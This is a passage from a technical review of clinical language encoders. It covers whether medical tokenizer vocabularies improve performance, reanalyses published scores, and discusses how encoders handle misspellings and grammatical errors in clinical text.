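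A model could also score high on the cardiology letters without a medical vocabulary. GeBERTa, a German encoder with a general vocabulary and a newer design, scored 90.37, almost the same as the 90.40 in the table. About 8% of its training text was medical.

Each score comes from the best of 28 fine-tuning runs, one for each combination of seven learning rates and four batch sizes. The developers chose the best run using separate validation data, so the method treats both encoders equally, but it does not show how much a score would change if they repeated the run.

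The classification results suggest that it could change a lot. Three other encoders with GeistBERT's vocabulary scored 76.0, 80.7 and 88.1 on CLEF, so a difference of 0.94 points is weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary. On JSynCC, the precision and recall figures show that the general-vocabulary encoder got 79 of 81 labels right and the medical-vocabulary encoder got 77, so the whole drop of 2.39 points comes from two labels.

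### Errors in the ChristBERT scores

The published results contain several inconsistencies. For the general-vocabulary encoder on discharge summaries, the table gives 82.09 but the text gives 83.33, which would reduce the gain from 2.65 points to 1.41. The supplement supports the table. Its percentages for each entity type correspond to 298 correct answers among 364 marked passages, with 362 true entities to find:

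F1 = 2 × 298 ÷ (364 + 362) = 82.09%

A more serious problem is that the two encoders don't seem to have been scored against the same set of true entities, although they used the same documents. By the same arithmetic, the medical-vocabulary encoder's percentages correspond to 444 true entities, not 362. On the cardiology letters, the totals are 821 for the general vocabulary and 990 for the medical one.

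The limit on input length may explain this. For these two test sets, the developers set it at 64 tokens and say they divided longer passages into several inputs. If some text was still lost, more would be lost with the general vocabulary, because it uses more tokens per word. The other encoders with GeistBERT's vocabulary also have totals of 362 and 821, which fits this explanation.

It is hard to say which encoder the mismatch favours, because the extra entities could be easier or harder than the rest. If the general-vocabulary encoder was never given them, its score leaves out entities that it would miss in real use, so the true gain from the medical vocabulary would be larger than measured.

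Even without this problem, chance in the choice of test documents could account for both gains. Treating each entity as an independent trial gives a standard error for the difference of about 2.6 points on the discharge summaries and 1.4 points on the cardiology letters, and each gain is about one standard error.

Some rows in the table also repeat. The continued version of ChristBERT, which started from GeistBERT's weights, has the same precision, recall and F1 as GeistBERT on the cardiology letters. Its row for the oncology guidelines matches GeistBERT's row for the discharge summaries. GeBERTa and another baseline, medBERT.de, have identical rows for the discharge summaries.

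These repeats affect the developers' advice but not the comparison of vocabularies. The supplement's figures imply that the continued encoder scored about 89.3 on the cardiology letters, level with the general-vocabulary encoder trained from scratch, rather than the published 87.57. On the guidelines, its published score of 77.69 is the highest, but in the supplement it scores below both other ChristBERT encoders on three of the four largest entity types. The claim that continued pretraining works best on guidelines is therefore probably based on a copying error.

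### Radiology reports with and without pretraining

Warr and colleagues tested vocabulary on a different kind of task, writing the conclusion of a radiology report from its findings. They compared three kinds of byte-pair vocabulary: the general one from OpenAI's GPT-2 (about 50,000 tokens), a medical one built from PubMed abstracts (30,000), and one built from each set of radiology reports (9,000 to 11,000). For each vocabulary, they trained one small generative model only on the reports and another on PubMed abstracts and then the reports.

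The ROUGE-L scores below, given on a scale of 0 to 100, measure how many words the model's conclusion shares with the radiologist's in the same order.

| Reports | Pretraining | General vocabulary | PubMed vocabulary | Radiology vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | None | 21.4 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| Chest X-ray | PubMed | 22.0 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Chest CT | None | 39.5 | 40.0 | 42.3 |
| Chest CT | PubMed | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.8 |
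| PET-CT (cancer) | None | 23.4 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| PET-CT (cancer) | PubMed | 26.1 | 27.7 | 28.0 |

Without pretraining, models with the radiology vocabulary scored higher than models with the general one on all three sets of reports, by 2.8 to 13.0 points. Pretraining narrowed the gap from 2.8 to 1.7 points on CT reports and from 6.4 to 1.9 on PET-CT reports. The PET-CT gap narrowed partly because the score with the radiology vocabulary fell. On chest X-rays, the gap widened slightly, from 13.0 to 13.9.

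Warr and colleagues also used software to check whether the conclusions mentioned the right diseases. On CT reports, pretraining raised F1 from 47.9 to 62.0 with the general vocabulary and from 54.7 to 61.6 with the radiology one, which left the general vocabulary slightly ahead. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model how the fragments of medical words relate to each other. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues proposed that encoders compensate in the same way.

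The X-ray result doesn't fit this explanation well. The X-ray collection is by far the largest of the three, so it should have given the model the best chance to learn what the fragments mean. Other differences between the models may have contributed. Warr and colleagues changed the batch size and maximum input length to suit each vocabulary, and the vocabularies differ about fivefold in size. The models are so small that the table of vectors for 50,000 tokens holds about as many weights as all eight layers together. Warr and colleagues also report no repeated runs.

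Their case for saving memory is stronger because it does not depend on test scores. They estimate the memory needed to store a model's intermediate results during training as:

memory = 2BSV + 2BSD + N × (16BSD + 2BS²H)

B is the number of passages per step, S the number of tokens per passage, V the vocabulary size, D the number of values per token (512 in their models), N the number of layers (8) and H the number of sets of attention weights in each layer (8). If a report takes 200 tokens with a radiology vocabulary of 9,400 entries and 400 with a general vocabulary of 50,000, the general vocabulary needs nearly four times the memory. A hospital with one graphics processor might choose a specialised vocabulary for this reason alone.

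### French text and two ways of building a vocabulary

Studies from 2020 to 2024 had already produced mixed results. Labrak and colleagues ran the best controlled of them, a French experiment that trained all 16 encoders for 20 hours with the same settings and random seed. They averaged four fine-tuning runs per task. The table gives the average F1 over the 13 entity recognition tasks for the vocabularies without added word parts.

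| Vocabulary built from | Byte-pair encoding | SentencePiece |
|---|---|---|
| French medical text | 63.92 | 65.05 |
| General web text | 64.63 | 64.22 |
| French Wikipedia | 64.15 | 64.06 |

The medical vocabulary came last when it was built with byte-pair encoding but first, by 0.8 to 1.0 points, when it was built with SentencePiece. This reversal suggests that medical text does not reliably produce a better vocabulary.

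However, the averages mix very different tasks. Four of the 13 involve marking expressions of negation or doubt, such as the French for "no" or "possibly", and there is little reason to expect a medical vocabulary to help with these. Results for medical terms are more consistent in some kinds of document. On the drug leaflets in the QUAERO dataset, the medical vocabulary scored 65.6 with byte-pair encoding, against 62.1 and 63.1 for the two general vocabularies. With SentencePiece, it scored 65.5, against 62.8 and 62.7. All four general-vocabulary scores differed significantly from the medical vocabulary's in the researchers' t-tests.

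On two sets of clinical cases, E3C and DEFT-2021, the medical vocabulary also gave higher scores in every comparison for clinical entities, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On the research article titles in QUAERO, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

Such results can easily mislead when the dataset is small. On the drug documents in another dataset, Mantra-GSC, the byte-pair vocabulary built from medical text scored 8.4 points below the one built from web text, but the SentencePiece vocabulary built from medical text scored 6.1 points above its web-text counterpart.

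The medical vocabulary's apparent lead in classification comes mostly from one task, DEFT-2020, in which the model picks which of three sentences is most similar to a given one. With byte-pair encoding, the medical vocabulary averaged 79.8 over six tasks, against 78.2 for the web-text vocabulary and 77.6 for the Wikipedia vocabulary. Without DEFT-2020, it averaged 77.6 and came last, though the three averages were within 0.4 points of each other. Scores on DEFT-2020 ranged from 57.6 to 91.0 across the 16 encoders, so the task seems too unstable to support a conclusion about vocabulary.

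The medical vocabularies also had a slight advantage because they used about 10% fewer tokens per word than the general French ones. An encoder with a medical vocabulary therefore probably processed more text in its 20 hours of training.

### A vocabulary built from hospital notes

The French vocabularies came from a mixture of medical sources. Carrino, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Biomedical and Clinical Language Models for Spanish*, tested whether a vocabulary built only from clinical text works better. They trained two encoders on the same 968 million words of biomedical text and 91 million words of hospital documents. Both encoders had vocabularies of 52,000 tokens, one built from all the text and the other from the hospital documents alone. The table shows average F1 and standard deviation over five runs.

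| Test set | Documents | Mixed vocabulary | Clinical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmaCoNER | Published clinical cases (drugs and chemicals) | 90.04 ± 0.13 | 89.29 ± 0.52 |
| CANTEMIST | Cancer case reports (tumour types) | 83.34 ± 0.39 | 84.41 ± 0.33 |
| ICTUSnet | Hospital discharge reports (stroke) | 88.08 ± 0.12 | 88.45 ± 0.63 |

The clinical vocabulary led by only 0.37 points on ICTUSnet, the only set of real hospital documents, where it should have had the clearest advantage. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation between its own runs. The differences on the other two sets were larger than the variation between runs, but one favoured the clinical vocabulary and the other favoured the mixed one. The experiment had no encoder trained on the same text with a general vocabulary, so it can't show how much either medical vocabulary improved on a general one.

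Carrino and colleagues also sorted the labelled terms by the number of pieces they split into. F1 was lower for terms with more pieces, especially at seven or more. They took this as evidence that splitting does harm, but many of the terms with the most pieces are long phrases, and a model has more chances to get the boundaries of a long phrase wrong even if it keeps every word whole.

Their results on masking are more informative. Whole-word masking raised the scores of an encoder with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens by about 0.4 points on each of the three test sets. With a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens, it raised one score by 0.1 and lowered the others by 0.2 and 0.9. Levine and colleagues also found, in English, that whole-word masking helps most when a small vocabulary splits many words.

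A vocabulary can also suit hospital notes better without containing more medical terms. In *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes*, Paik and von der Wense (2025) further trained the standard versions of BERT with and without capital letters on the same hospital notes. Ignoring capitals cut the number of tokens by 11% on the notes but by only 4% on general web text, because notes use capitals irregularly. The 11% reduction is about as large as the one from a French medical vocabulary.

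After the longer of two training periods, the version of BERT without capitals scored 88.0 on concept extraction, against 87.8 for the version with them. It also scored 93.5 against 92.9 on one de-identification test, and 83.3 against 81.3 on MedNLI. The two versions began with different weights as well as different vocabularies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary either. Still, it suggests that developers may get some of the benefit of a new vocabulary from the much simpler step of choosing a model without capitals.

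### Starting again or continuing from a general model

Developers often choose between training a new medical encoder and continuing from a general one. El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Re-train or Train from Scratch?*, compared the two with the same settings and total training. They trained one encoder on general text and then on a billion words of PubMed abstracts and hospital notes, using BERT's vocabulary throughout. They trained another on the medical text twice, using a medical vocabulary. They fine-tuned each encoder ten times per task.

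| Task | General vocabulary, general then medical text | Medical vocabulary, medical text twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept extraction, hospital notes | 89.00 ± 0.17 | 89.20 ± 0.20 | +0.20 |
| MedNLI (inference), hospital notes | 84.91 ± 0.46 | 84.32 ± 0.73 | −0.59 |
| ChemProt (relations), abstracts | 72.29 ± 0.58 | 72.97 ± 0.46 | +0.68 |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 78.82 ± 1.11 | 80.11 ± 0.79 | +1.29 |

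These differences are about as large as the variation between single runs, but they are between averages of ten runs, so the differences between these particular encoders are probably real. The vocabulary may not explain them, though, because each encoder was pretrained only once and the training text changed along with the vocabulary. The second encoder had twice as much exposure to medical text, which should have helped it whatever its vocabulary.

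The experiment also shows that the encoders need equal computation for a fair comparison, because with unequal training El Boukkouri and colleagues could have reached either conclusion. After one pass through the medical text, the encoder with the medical vocabulary scored below the continued one on three of the four tasks. After the second pass, it scored above the continued one on three.

They recommend continuing to train a general model because this takes less computation and performs about as well. Lamproudis, Henriksson and Dalianis (2022), in *Evaluating Pretraining Strategies for Clinical BERT Models*, likewise found that adapting a general model takes fewer passes through clinical text than training on clinical text alone. Touchent and de la Clergerie report that a French encoder adapted from a general model performed competitively with one trained from scratch on a larger medical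 collection, using a fraction of the computation.

### Vocabulary against model size

In the NVIDIA study *BioMegatron*, Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim for vocabulary, calling it the most important factor in entity recognition, ahead of model size. BERT's vocabulary split each word in chemical names into 3.0 pieces on average, while their two biomedical vocabularies averaged 1.8 and 1.5.

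Their comparison does not separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of model size. In the entity recognition results, the encoders with biomedical vocabularies have 345 million weights, and those with BERT's vocabularies have 800 million or 1.2 billion. The researchers also trained some encoders with 345 million weights and a general vocabulary, but these results do not include them.

The results also vary by type of entity. On chemical names, the smaller encoders scored 92.9 and 92.5, and the 800-million-weight encoder scored 92.1. On disease names in one dataset, the larger encoder scored 87.8 and the smaller ones 87.1 and 87.0. On disease names in the other dataset, the larger encoder scored 87.9, between the two smaller ones. Shin and colleagues also found that changing how they labelled the pieces of a word could change F1 by about 2 points, more than most of these differences.

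Shin and colleagues report that biomedical vocabularies gave much worse results on question answering, whereas in the PubMedBERT comparison most of the gain came from question answering. They suggest the cause was that they first fine-tuned their models on general questions about Wikipedia articles, which a biomedical vocabulary is poorly suited to. A medical vocabulary can therefore be a disadvantage when part of the training uses ordinary English.

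### Where the gains appear and how certain they are

A medical vocabulary is most likely to help an encoder with entity recognition in clinical documents and drug leaflets. It improves scores on German hospital letters, French clinical cases and French drug leaflets, mostly by 0.2 to 3.5 points. It helps less on edited scientific writing, where it makes almost no difference on German guidelines and small, inconsistent differences on French article titles. This is roughly what one would expect if rare spellings and drug names cause the trouble, though in the Spanish results, building a vocabulary from hospital documents alone adds little.

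A medical vocabulary does not reliably improve classification. The larger gains in writing radiology conclusions occur in small models, and on two of the three sets of reports they mostly disappear after pretraining.

The best evidence that a gain exceeds the variation between fine-tuning runs comes from the drug leaflets, where the gain appears with both methods of building the vocabulary and is statistically significant. The German gains are larger than many others in this field, but nobody has measured how much those scores vary between runs.

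None of these studies measured how much results vary between pretraining runs, so even the drug leaflet result could partly reflect a lucky set of starting weights. Each of the two German encoders took about a week to pretrain on two or four graphics processors, so measuring this variation with three runs per vocabulary would take only about six weeks on the same equipment.

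## Whether word splitting explains failures on misspellings and grammatical errors

A single wrong letter can make BERT's tokenizer split a word it would otherwise keep whole. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) replaced random letters in film reviews and other everyday text with letters from neighbouring keys. BERT's vocabulary contains "nature", but its tokenizer splits "natuee" into nat, ##ue, ##e. It splits "rathee", a misspelling of "rather", into rat, ##hee. Kumar and colleagues argue that BERT does badly on misspelled text because it can't derive the meaning of a word like "nature" from such pieces.

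If word splitting explains these failures, misspellings harm a model in much the same way as medical words missing from its vocabulary. But a misspelling also removes information about which word the writer meant, as when "form" is typed as "from". It also makes the text less like the model's training text, a kind of distribution shift. *AMMU* (2021), a survey of biomedical encoders, gives both the extra fragments and the lack of training on misspelled text as reasons for failure. Researchers can separate these causes by testing errors that leave every word unsplit, and by testing models that don't use fragments.

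Kumar and colleagues gave BERT unsplit words, but BERT had been trained on split words and treated every word outside its vocabulary as unknown. Its score for judging sentence similarity fell from 89 to 69 even on correctly spelled text.

How much an error changes the fragments depends on where it falls. The toy vocabulary used earlier for "naloxone" gives these splits:

| Spelling | Error | Fragments |
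|---|---|---|
| naloxone | None | na, ##lo, ##xon, ##e |
| nalxone | First "o" missing | na, ##l, ##xon, ##e |
| naloxne | Second "o" missing | na, ##lo, ##x, ##n, ##e |
| naloxnoe | "o" and "n" swapped | na, ##lo, ##x, ##n, ##o, ##e |

The first misspelling keeps three of the four original fragments, and the others keep the beginning and the final "e". A medical vocabulary gives no obvious protection against misspellings. PubMedBERT has a single token for "naloxone", and an error inside the word removes that token, so the correct and misspelled versions share no tokens when they enter the network.

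### How common errors are in real notes

Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, measured errors in progress notes from 26 Australian aged care homes. Staff had written "overnite", "bfast" and "conti nue", along with ungrammatical phrases such as "she is look so confused". The researchers split each note at its spaces and calculated:

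error rate = words containing an error ÷ all words

On average, 7.5% of the words in a note were damaged, or three words in a note of 40. The standard deviation was 8.2 percentage points, so some notes had a much higher share of damaged words than others.

This rate covers misspellings and missing spaces but not grammar or punctuation, because Sarwar and colleagues found grammatical errors too hard to count consistently. They used Mixtral, an open generative model, to find the errors, and compared its results with a manual count on 136 notes. Mixtral wrongly flagged shorthand such as "ADL" (activities of daily living) and "RN" (registered nurse), and sometimes reported misspellings that were not in the note. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower.

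To measure how much the errors affected prediction, the researchers had Mixtral correct the notes and then predicted which residents would have depression or a fall. Correction changed the area under the ROC curve by only 0.002 to 0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Mixtral only reduced the error rate from 7.5% to 3.4% in the manually checked notes, so the study compared notes with many errors to notes with fewer.

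Sarwar and colleagues added misspellings and missing spaces to MIMIC notes, at rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and used models to predict from them which patients would die. They report that most models tolerated error rates below 10% but did significantly worse at 10% and above, and they recommend correcting any dataset above that level.

The 10% threshold is approximate. Sarwar and colleagues tested error rates in steps of five percentage points, so the decline could begin anywhere between 5% and 10%. They also assumed that the original MIMIC notes contained no errors, because no study had reported any. That is doubtful for notes typed by intensive care staff, so the real error rates were probably higher than the labels.

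The threshold also applies to a task that is fairly tolerant of misspellings. ClinicalBERT produced a vector for each token, and the researchers averaged these vectors over all of a patient's selected notes before making a prediction, so one misspelled word had little influence. By contrast, a model that has to mark the name of a drug depends heavily on how that name is spelled. The best predictions in this study came from weighted counts of whole words, which involve no fragments, and these predictions also got worse as errors increased.

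Errors do more damage in short texts. When Kumar and colleagues replaced 2.5% of characters, which would affect about one in eight five-letter words, BERT's F1 fell from 93 to 85 on one set of film reviews and from 89 to 86 on another. Its similarity score fell from 89 to 84. They had put the same kind of errors into the training text, so BERT had some chance to adapt to them.

Replacing letters with neighbouring keys is not very realistic, however. *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* classifies 211 misspellings from emergency and progress notes. The writer left out a letter in 49% of them, swapped two letters in 19%, added a letter in 15%, and used a wrong letter in only 13%.

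Dictated notes contain different kinds of errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* reports 3,892 errors in the software's drafts of 75 discharge summaries, about 52 per document. After transcriptionists and doctors corrected the drafts, 163 errors remained, about two per document. Missing and added words made up 62% of the errors in the drafts. A better vocabulary would not help with missing words, because a missing word creates no new fragments.

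### Sixteen small changes to clinical text

Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, made the broadest test of clinical encoders. They used three models that had trained on MIMIC notes:

- ClinicalBERT, which splits words with BERT's vocabulary.
- ClinicalXLNet, based on a general model that learns to predict words in varying orders.
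- ClinicalELMo, based on an older design that builds each word's vector from its letters and so has no fragments.

They fine-tuned the models on four tasks: marking participants, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts; classifying relations between medical problems, tests and treatments in patient reports; natural language inference on MedNLI; and rating how similar two clinical sentences are. They altered the test text in 16 ways and left the training text unchanged.

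Seven perturbations affect characters. They delete, insert, double, replace or swap letters, change capitalization, or substitute a common misspelling from a list on Wikipedia. The other nine affect words. They abbreviate a phrase, write out an abbreviation, repeat a word, make a verb disagree with its subject, change a verb's tense, delete a word, reorder words, add or remove a negation, or substitute a similar word.

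On MedNLI, one character-level change per sample cut ClinicalBERT's accuracy from 82.35% by an average of 6.31 points. The test has 1,422 sentence pairs, so the number of wrong answers rose from about 251 to about 341:

1,422 × (100% − 82.35%) ≈ 251

1,422 × (100% − 76.04%) ≈ 341

The first change added 90 mistakes, an increase of more than a third. With up to four changes per sample, accuracy fell by 12.19 points, for a total of about 424 wrong answers. The first change therefore caused about half of that drop.

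In one example, ClinicalBERT correctly recognised that "No apparent residual symptoms" contradicts "The patient has severe abdominal pain". When "symptoms" was misspelled as "symtpoms" and "severe" as "seveer", it classed the pair as neutral.

To check whether people could still understand the altered text, Moradi and colleagues gave 50 samples to ten people who had a medical degree or were studying for one. Thirty samples came from the character-level changes and the five word-level changes least likely to affect meaning. By majority vote, 87% of these were understandable and meant the same as before, 3% had changed meaning, and the vote was tied on the rest. The other 20 samples came from deleting, reordering, negating and substituting words. Of those, 30% kept their meaning and 40% no longer made sense. The readers agreed only moderately with one another.

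For those four riskier changes, the researchers therefore reviewed the altered text by hand. They corrected labels that no longer applied and discarded samples that made no sense, until they had 200 for each change and dataset. They also repeated the fine-tuning three times and found no significant difference from the first run.

The table below gives the average loss across the four tasks when each sample has one change, calculated from the published scores. It leaves out the four riskier changes, as well as changes of tense, which can matter in a medical history.

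| Change | ClinicalBERT | ClinicalELMo (reads letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter missing | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Extra letter | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Letter doubled | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Neighbouring key | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Letters swapped | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Common misspelling | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Capitals changed | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Phrase abbreviated | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Abbreviation written out | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Word repeated | 5.4 | 4.9 |
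| Verb disagrees with subject | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The capitalization results are some of the best evidence in this table that splitting words into fragments affects performance. "NASAL" and "nasal" are the same word to a reader, but ClinicalBERT's vocabulary is case-sensitive, so they get different tokens. When capitalization changed, ClinicalBERT lost 2.3 points more than ClinicalELMo, the largest such difference in the table.

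Word splitting is a harder way to explain why the models do worse when abbreviations are written out. Replacements such as "gastrointestinal" for "GI" lowered ClinicalBERT's score by 5.0 points and ClinicalELMo's by 4.7, even though they should make a sentence clearer. Both models seem to lose accuracy after almost any change to the original wording, whether or not the change produces odd fragments.

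### Wrong verbs cost about as much as wrong letters

Errors in verb agreement give the clearest comparison. Moradi and colleagues changed "The patient has been given a stool softener" to "The patient have been given a stool softener". "Has" and "have" are both in BERT's vocabulary, and the medical words do not change. If splitting were the only cause of failure, this error should barely affect BERT's performance.

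| Task | Loss from character-level changes | Loss from wrong verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trial details | 6.11 | 4.85 |
| Relation extraction | 4.54 | 6.54 |
| Inference | 6.31 | 5.88 |
| Sentence similarity | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Verb errors hurt ClinicalBERT's performance almost as much as misspellings did, and hurt it more in relation extraction. Splitting therefore can't be the whole cause of its failures on flawed text. Unfamiliar grammar doesn't fully explain them either, because ClinicalBERT was trained on hospital notes, which contain many grammatical errors.

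The comparison doesn't rule out splitting as the cause of the losses from misspellings, since different causes can lower scores by the same amount. It also averages F1, accuracy and correlation together, so a difference of 0.3 points means little. Finally, some texts have no suitable verb to change, while all of them have letters that can be changed. If Moradi and colleagues left the texts without a suitable verb in the test sets unaltered, the average understates how much a wrong verb lowers scores on the texts that were changed.

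The near-tie also doesn't hold for every kind of text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021), two of the same researchers, ran almost the same test on general models. They tested the large version of BERT on five everyday tasks, such as classifying questions and film reviews. On average, character-level changes lowered scores by 13.5 points and wrong verb agreement lowered them by 4.3, so misspellings did about three times as much harm.

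Short texts may explain some of this difference. In the test question "How many hearts does an octopus have?", misspelling "octopus" removes most of what the question is about, while changing "does" to "do" leaves the topic clear. Clinical sentences often contain several medical words, so a model may have more context left when one is misspelled. The models and tasks also differ, so it is hard to say why ClinicalBERT was comparatively more sensitive to grammar.

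Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, studied grammar in more detail, again with general encoders. They collected errors from essays by university students learning English and introduced eight types into standard test sets. One method placed errors at random, in the proportions found in the essays, and the other searched for the errors most likely to make the model change its answer.

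A model can handle most grammatical errors and still fail on a few badly placed ones. When random errors altered about 14% of words, BERT changed 2% to 7% of the answers it had previously got right on the sentence tasks. Errors chosen to do the most damage altered only 7% to 10% of words, but they made BERT change 25% to 34% of its correct answers.

Verb agreement errors were the second most harmful type, after poor word choice. Successful attacks on BERT across three test sets used a verb agreement error 678 times and a singular or plural noun error 155 times. Both types usually add or remove an "s", so they change the spelling in much the same way and should do similar damage if the change in tokens were what mattered.

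Yin and colleagues also found that an error can do harm without splitting any words. They changed "this group of people" to "these group of people", hid one nearby word at a time, and had BERT predict it. The probability BERT gave to "group" fell by 0.41, while the probabilities for the other words within two places of the error fell by less than 0.1. "This" and "these" are both common words that BERT keeps whole, but the wrong one made BERT worse at predicting the noun that depends on it.

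### Encoders that read letters

Comparing ClinicalBERT with ClinicalELMo, which doesn't split words into fragments, gives a first estimate of how much fragments contribute to the losses from misspellings. Character-level changes lowered ClinicalBERT's scores by an average of 6.3 points and ClinicalELMo's by 5.0. Removing fragments might therefore prevent about a fifth of the loss, though the two models differ in other ways and ClinicalELMo had lower scores to begin with.

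Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, ran a harsher test on research abstracts. They used software to find the medical words and put a typo in nearly all of them, which altered about a third of all the words. One set of typos replaced letters with neighbouring keys, and another swapped adjacent letters. They measured how well each model marked chemicals and diseases in four test sets, averaging the results of ten training runs.

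| Model | How it reads words | F1, correct spelling | F1, misspelled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fragments | 82.1 | 46.6 | 35.5 |
| BlueBERT | Fragments | 83.3 | 48.9 | 34.4 |
| BioBERT | Fragments | 90.2 | 57.9 | 32.3 |
| ELMo | Letters | 84.8 | 54.5 | 30.3 |
| BioELMo | Letters | 88.8 | 67.0 | 21.8 |

BioELMo lost about a third fewer points than BioBERT, and the general ELMo lost about 15% fewer than BERT. Word splitting could account for differences of that size, but ELMo's design differs from BERT's throughout, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Even the best character-based model lost more than 20 points.

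El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, made a much closer comparison by changing only the part of BERT that turns words into starting vectors. CharacterBERT has no list of fragments to split words into. It builds a vector for each whole word in four steps:

1. It looks up 16 numbers for every character in the word.
2. A set of filters scans the word for patterns in runs of one to seven characters.
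3. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the word.
4. Two more layers combine these responses, and a final step reduces them to the 768 numbers that BERT expects.

The rest of the network is the same as BERT's. Because "naloxne" and "naloxone" both begin with "nalox", many filters respond to them in the same way, and their starting vectors can be similar. In BERT, the two words' sequences of vectors start to differ at the first fragment that is different.

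El Boukkouri and colleagues trained a BERT and a CharacterBERT under the same conditions, first on 3.4 billion words of general text and then on about a billion words of hospital notes and research abstracts. They fine-tuned each model ten times per task. These are the median scores of the medical versions:

| Task | BERT | CharacterBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept extraction, hospital notes | 89.01 | 89.24 | +0.23 |
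| MedNLI (inference) | 84.25 | 84.95 | +0.70 |
| ChemProt (relations) | 71.93 | 73.44 | +1.51 |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 77.93 | 80.38 | +2.45 |
| Clinical sentence similarity | 84.98 | 84.80 | −0.18 |

CharacterBERT did better than BERT on four of the five tasks, but only slightly on concept extraction, where one might expect badly split names to matter most. Some of its lead may come from being trained to predict whole hidden words, whereas BERT was trained to predict hidden fragments. Whole-word masking improves BERT even with its usual vocabulary. CharacterBERT also took longer to pretrain, at 55 hours compared with 26.5.

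The researchers then misspelled words in the MedNLI test by removing, adding, replacing or swapping letters. When each word had a 40% chance of being misspelled, CharacterBERT's lead over BERT grew from less than 1 point on the clean test to about 5 points. This is the best evidence that fragments make misspellings more harmful, because the two models are so alike. *CharBERT* (2020) reports a similar result on general text, using a model that adds information about letters to BERT's fragments. BERT lost more than 30% of its performance on misspelled tests, and the model with the added letter information lost the least of those compared.

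But a 40% error rate is more than five times the 7.5% in the Australian notes. If CharacterBERT's lead grows steadily with the number of errors, it would be about 1.5 points at 7.5%, and about half of that was already present on clean text. A model that reads letters still has to identify the intended word, and CharacterBERT's own accuracy also fell as misspellings increased.

### Practice with misspelled text

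If models fail on misspelled words mainly because they saw too few of them in training, training on misspelled text should help even when the vocabulary stays the same. Araujo and colleagues added misspelled copies of the training sentences and fine-tuned the models again. BioBERT's average F1 on misspelled text rose from 57.9 to 84.5, which recovered about four fifths of the loss, and its scores on correctly spelled text hardly changed. Its tokenizer still split the misspelled words into the same odd pieces, but the model had learned to use them.

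This result is probably too favourable, because the same program generated the typos in the training and test sentences, and real misspellings are more varied. El Boukkouri and colleagues also found that both of their models improved when they added misspellings to the training text as well, though CharacterBERT stayed ahead. Training on misspelled text therefore reduces the disadvantage of splitting words into fragments but doesn't remove it.

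Training on flawed text also helps models handle grammatical errors. Yin and colleagues tested BERT on whether two sentences mean the same thing, and its accuracy fell to 46% when they introduced the errors most harmful to it. After they added a small number of sentences with such errors to the training data, accuracy on the flawed test rose to 82%.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, tested whether BERT can learn from text in which nearly every word is misspelled. They kept the first and last letters of each word and put the others in alphabetical order, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". They trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text altered this way, and report that performance fell less than they had expected.

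One reason is that only about 0.12% of the distinct words in a large collection of British English become identical to another word when their inner letters are sorted. Context can usually show which word was meant. Given a sentence with a gap and the words that could fill it, such as "form" and "from", BERT chose the right one 96.6% of the time.

But the alphabetical spellings are easier to learn than real misspellings because each word is always spelled the same way. A nurse might misspell "naloxone" in dozens of ways, and each misspelling may appear in a model's training data only once or never. Rare medical terms pose the same problem.

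### Whether clinical encoders are more fragile than others

Moradi and colleagues showed that three clinical models lose accuracy on flawed text. They did not test a general model, so their results are not evidence that clinical encoders are more fragile than other encoders. Comparing their figures with those for general BERT in the companion study would be misleading because the tasks were different.

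Araujo and colleagues tested general and biomedical models on the same text. Among the three models that split words into fragments, BERT lost the most performance when medical words contained typos, and BioBERT lost the least. All three share BERT's vocabulary, so BioBERT's advantage must come mainly from its training. Araujo and colleagues suggest that BioBERT benefited from a larger and more varied collection of articles than BlueBERT had. Medical training therefore seems to make an encoder slightly less fragile on misspelled medical words.

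Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, compared a version of BlueBERT trained on PubMed abstracts with one also trained on MIMIC hospital notes. They concluded that the version without the notes was better prepared in most cases, even though the notes contain real misspellings. For chemical names, it scored 70.8 on text with neighbouring-key typos, while the version with the notes scored 57.8.

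That gap may be a labelling error. The 2021 paper reverses the abstracts-only model's two scores, giving 58.3 for neighbouring keys and 70.8 for swapped letters. If the later labels are right, the two versions are within 2 points on both kinds of typo. They were also close on disease names, at 36.8 and 36.0 for neighbouring keys and 44.1 and 46.7 for swapped letters. On this evidence, training on hospital notes made little difference to how well BlueBERT handles misspelled research abstracts. The group did not test it on misspelled notes, where the extra training would be most likely to help.

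### Reworded medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) appears to test clinical encoders on rewording that introduces no mistakes. The study took 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and reworded them in two harmless ways. Lexical changes replaced words with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". Syntactic changes altered sentence structure, for example from "The nurse administered the drug" to "It was the nurse who administered the drug".

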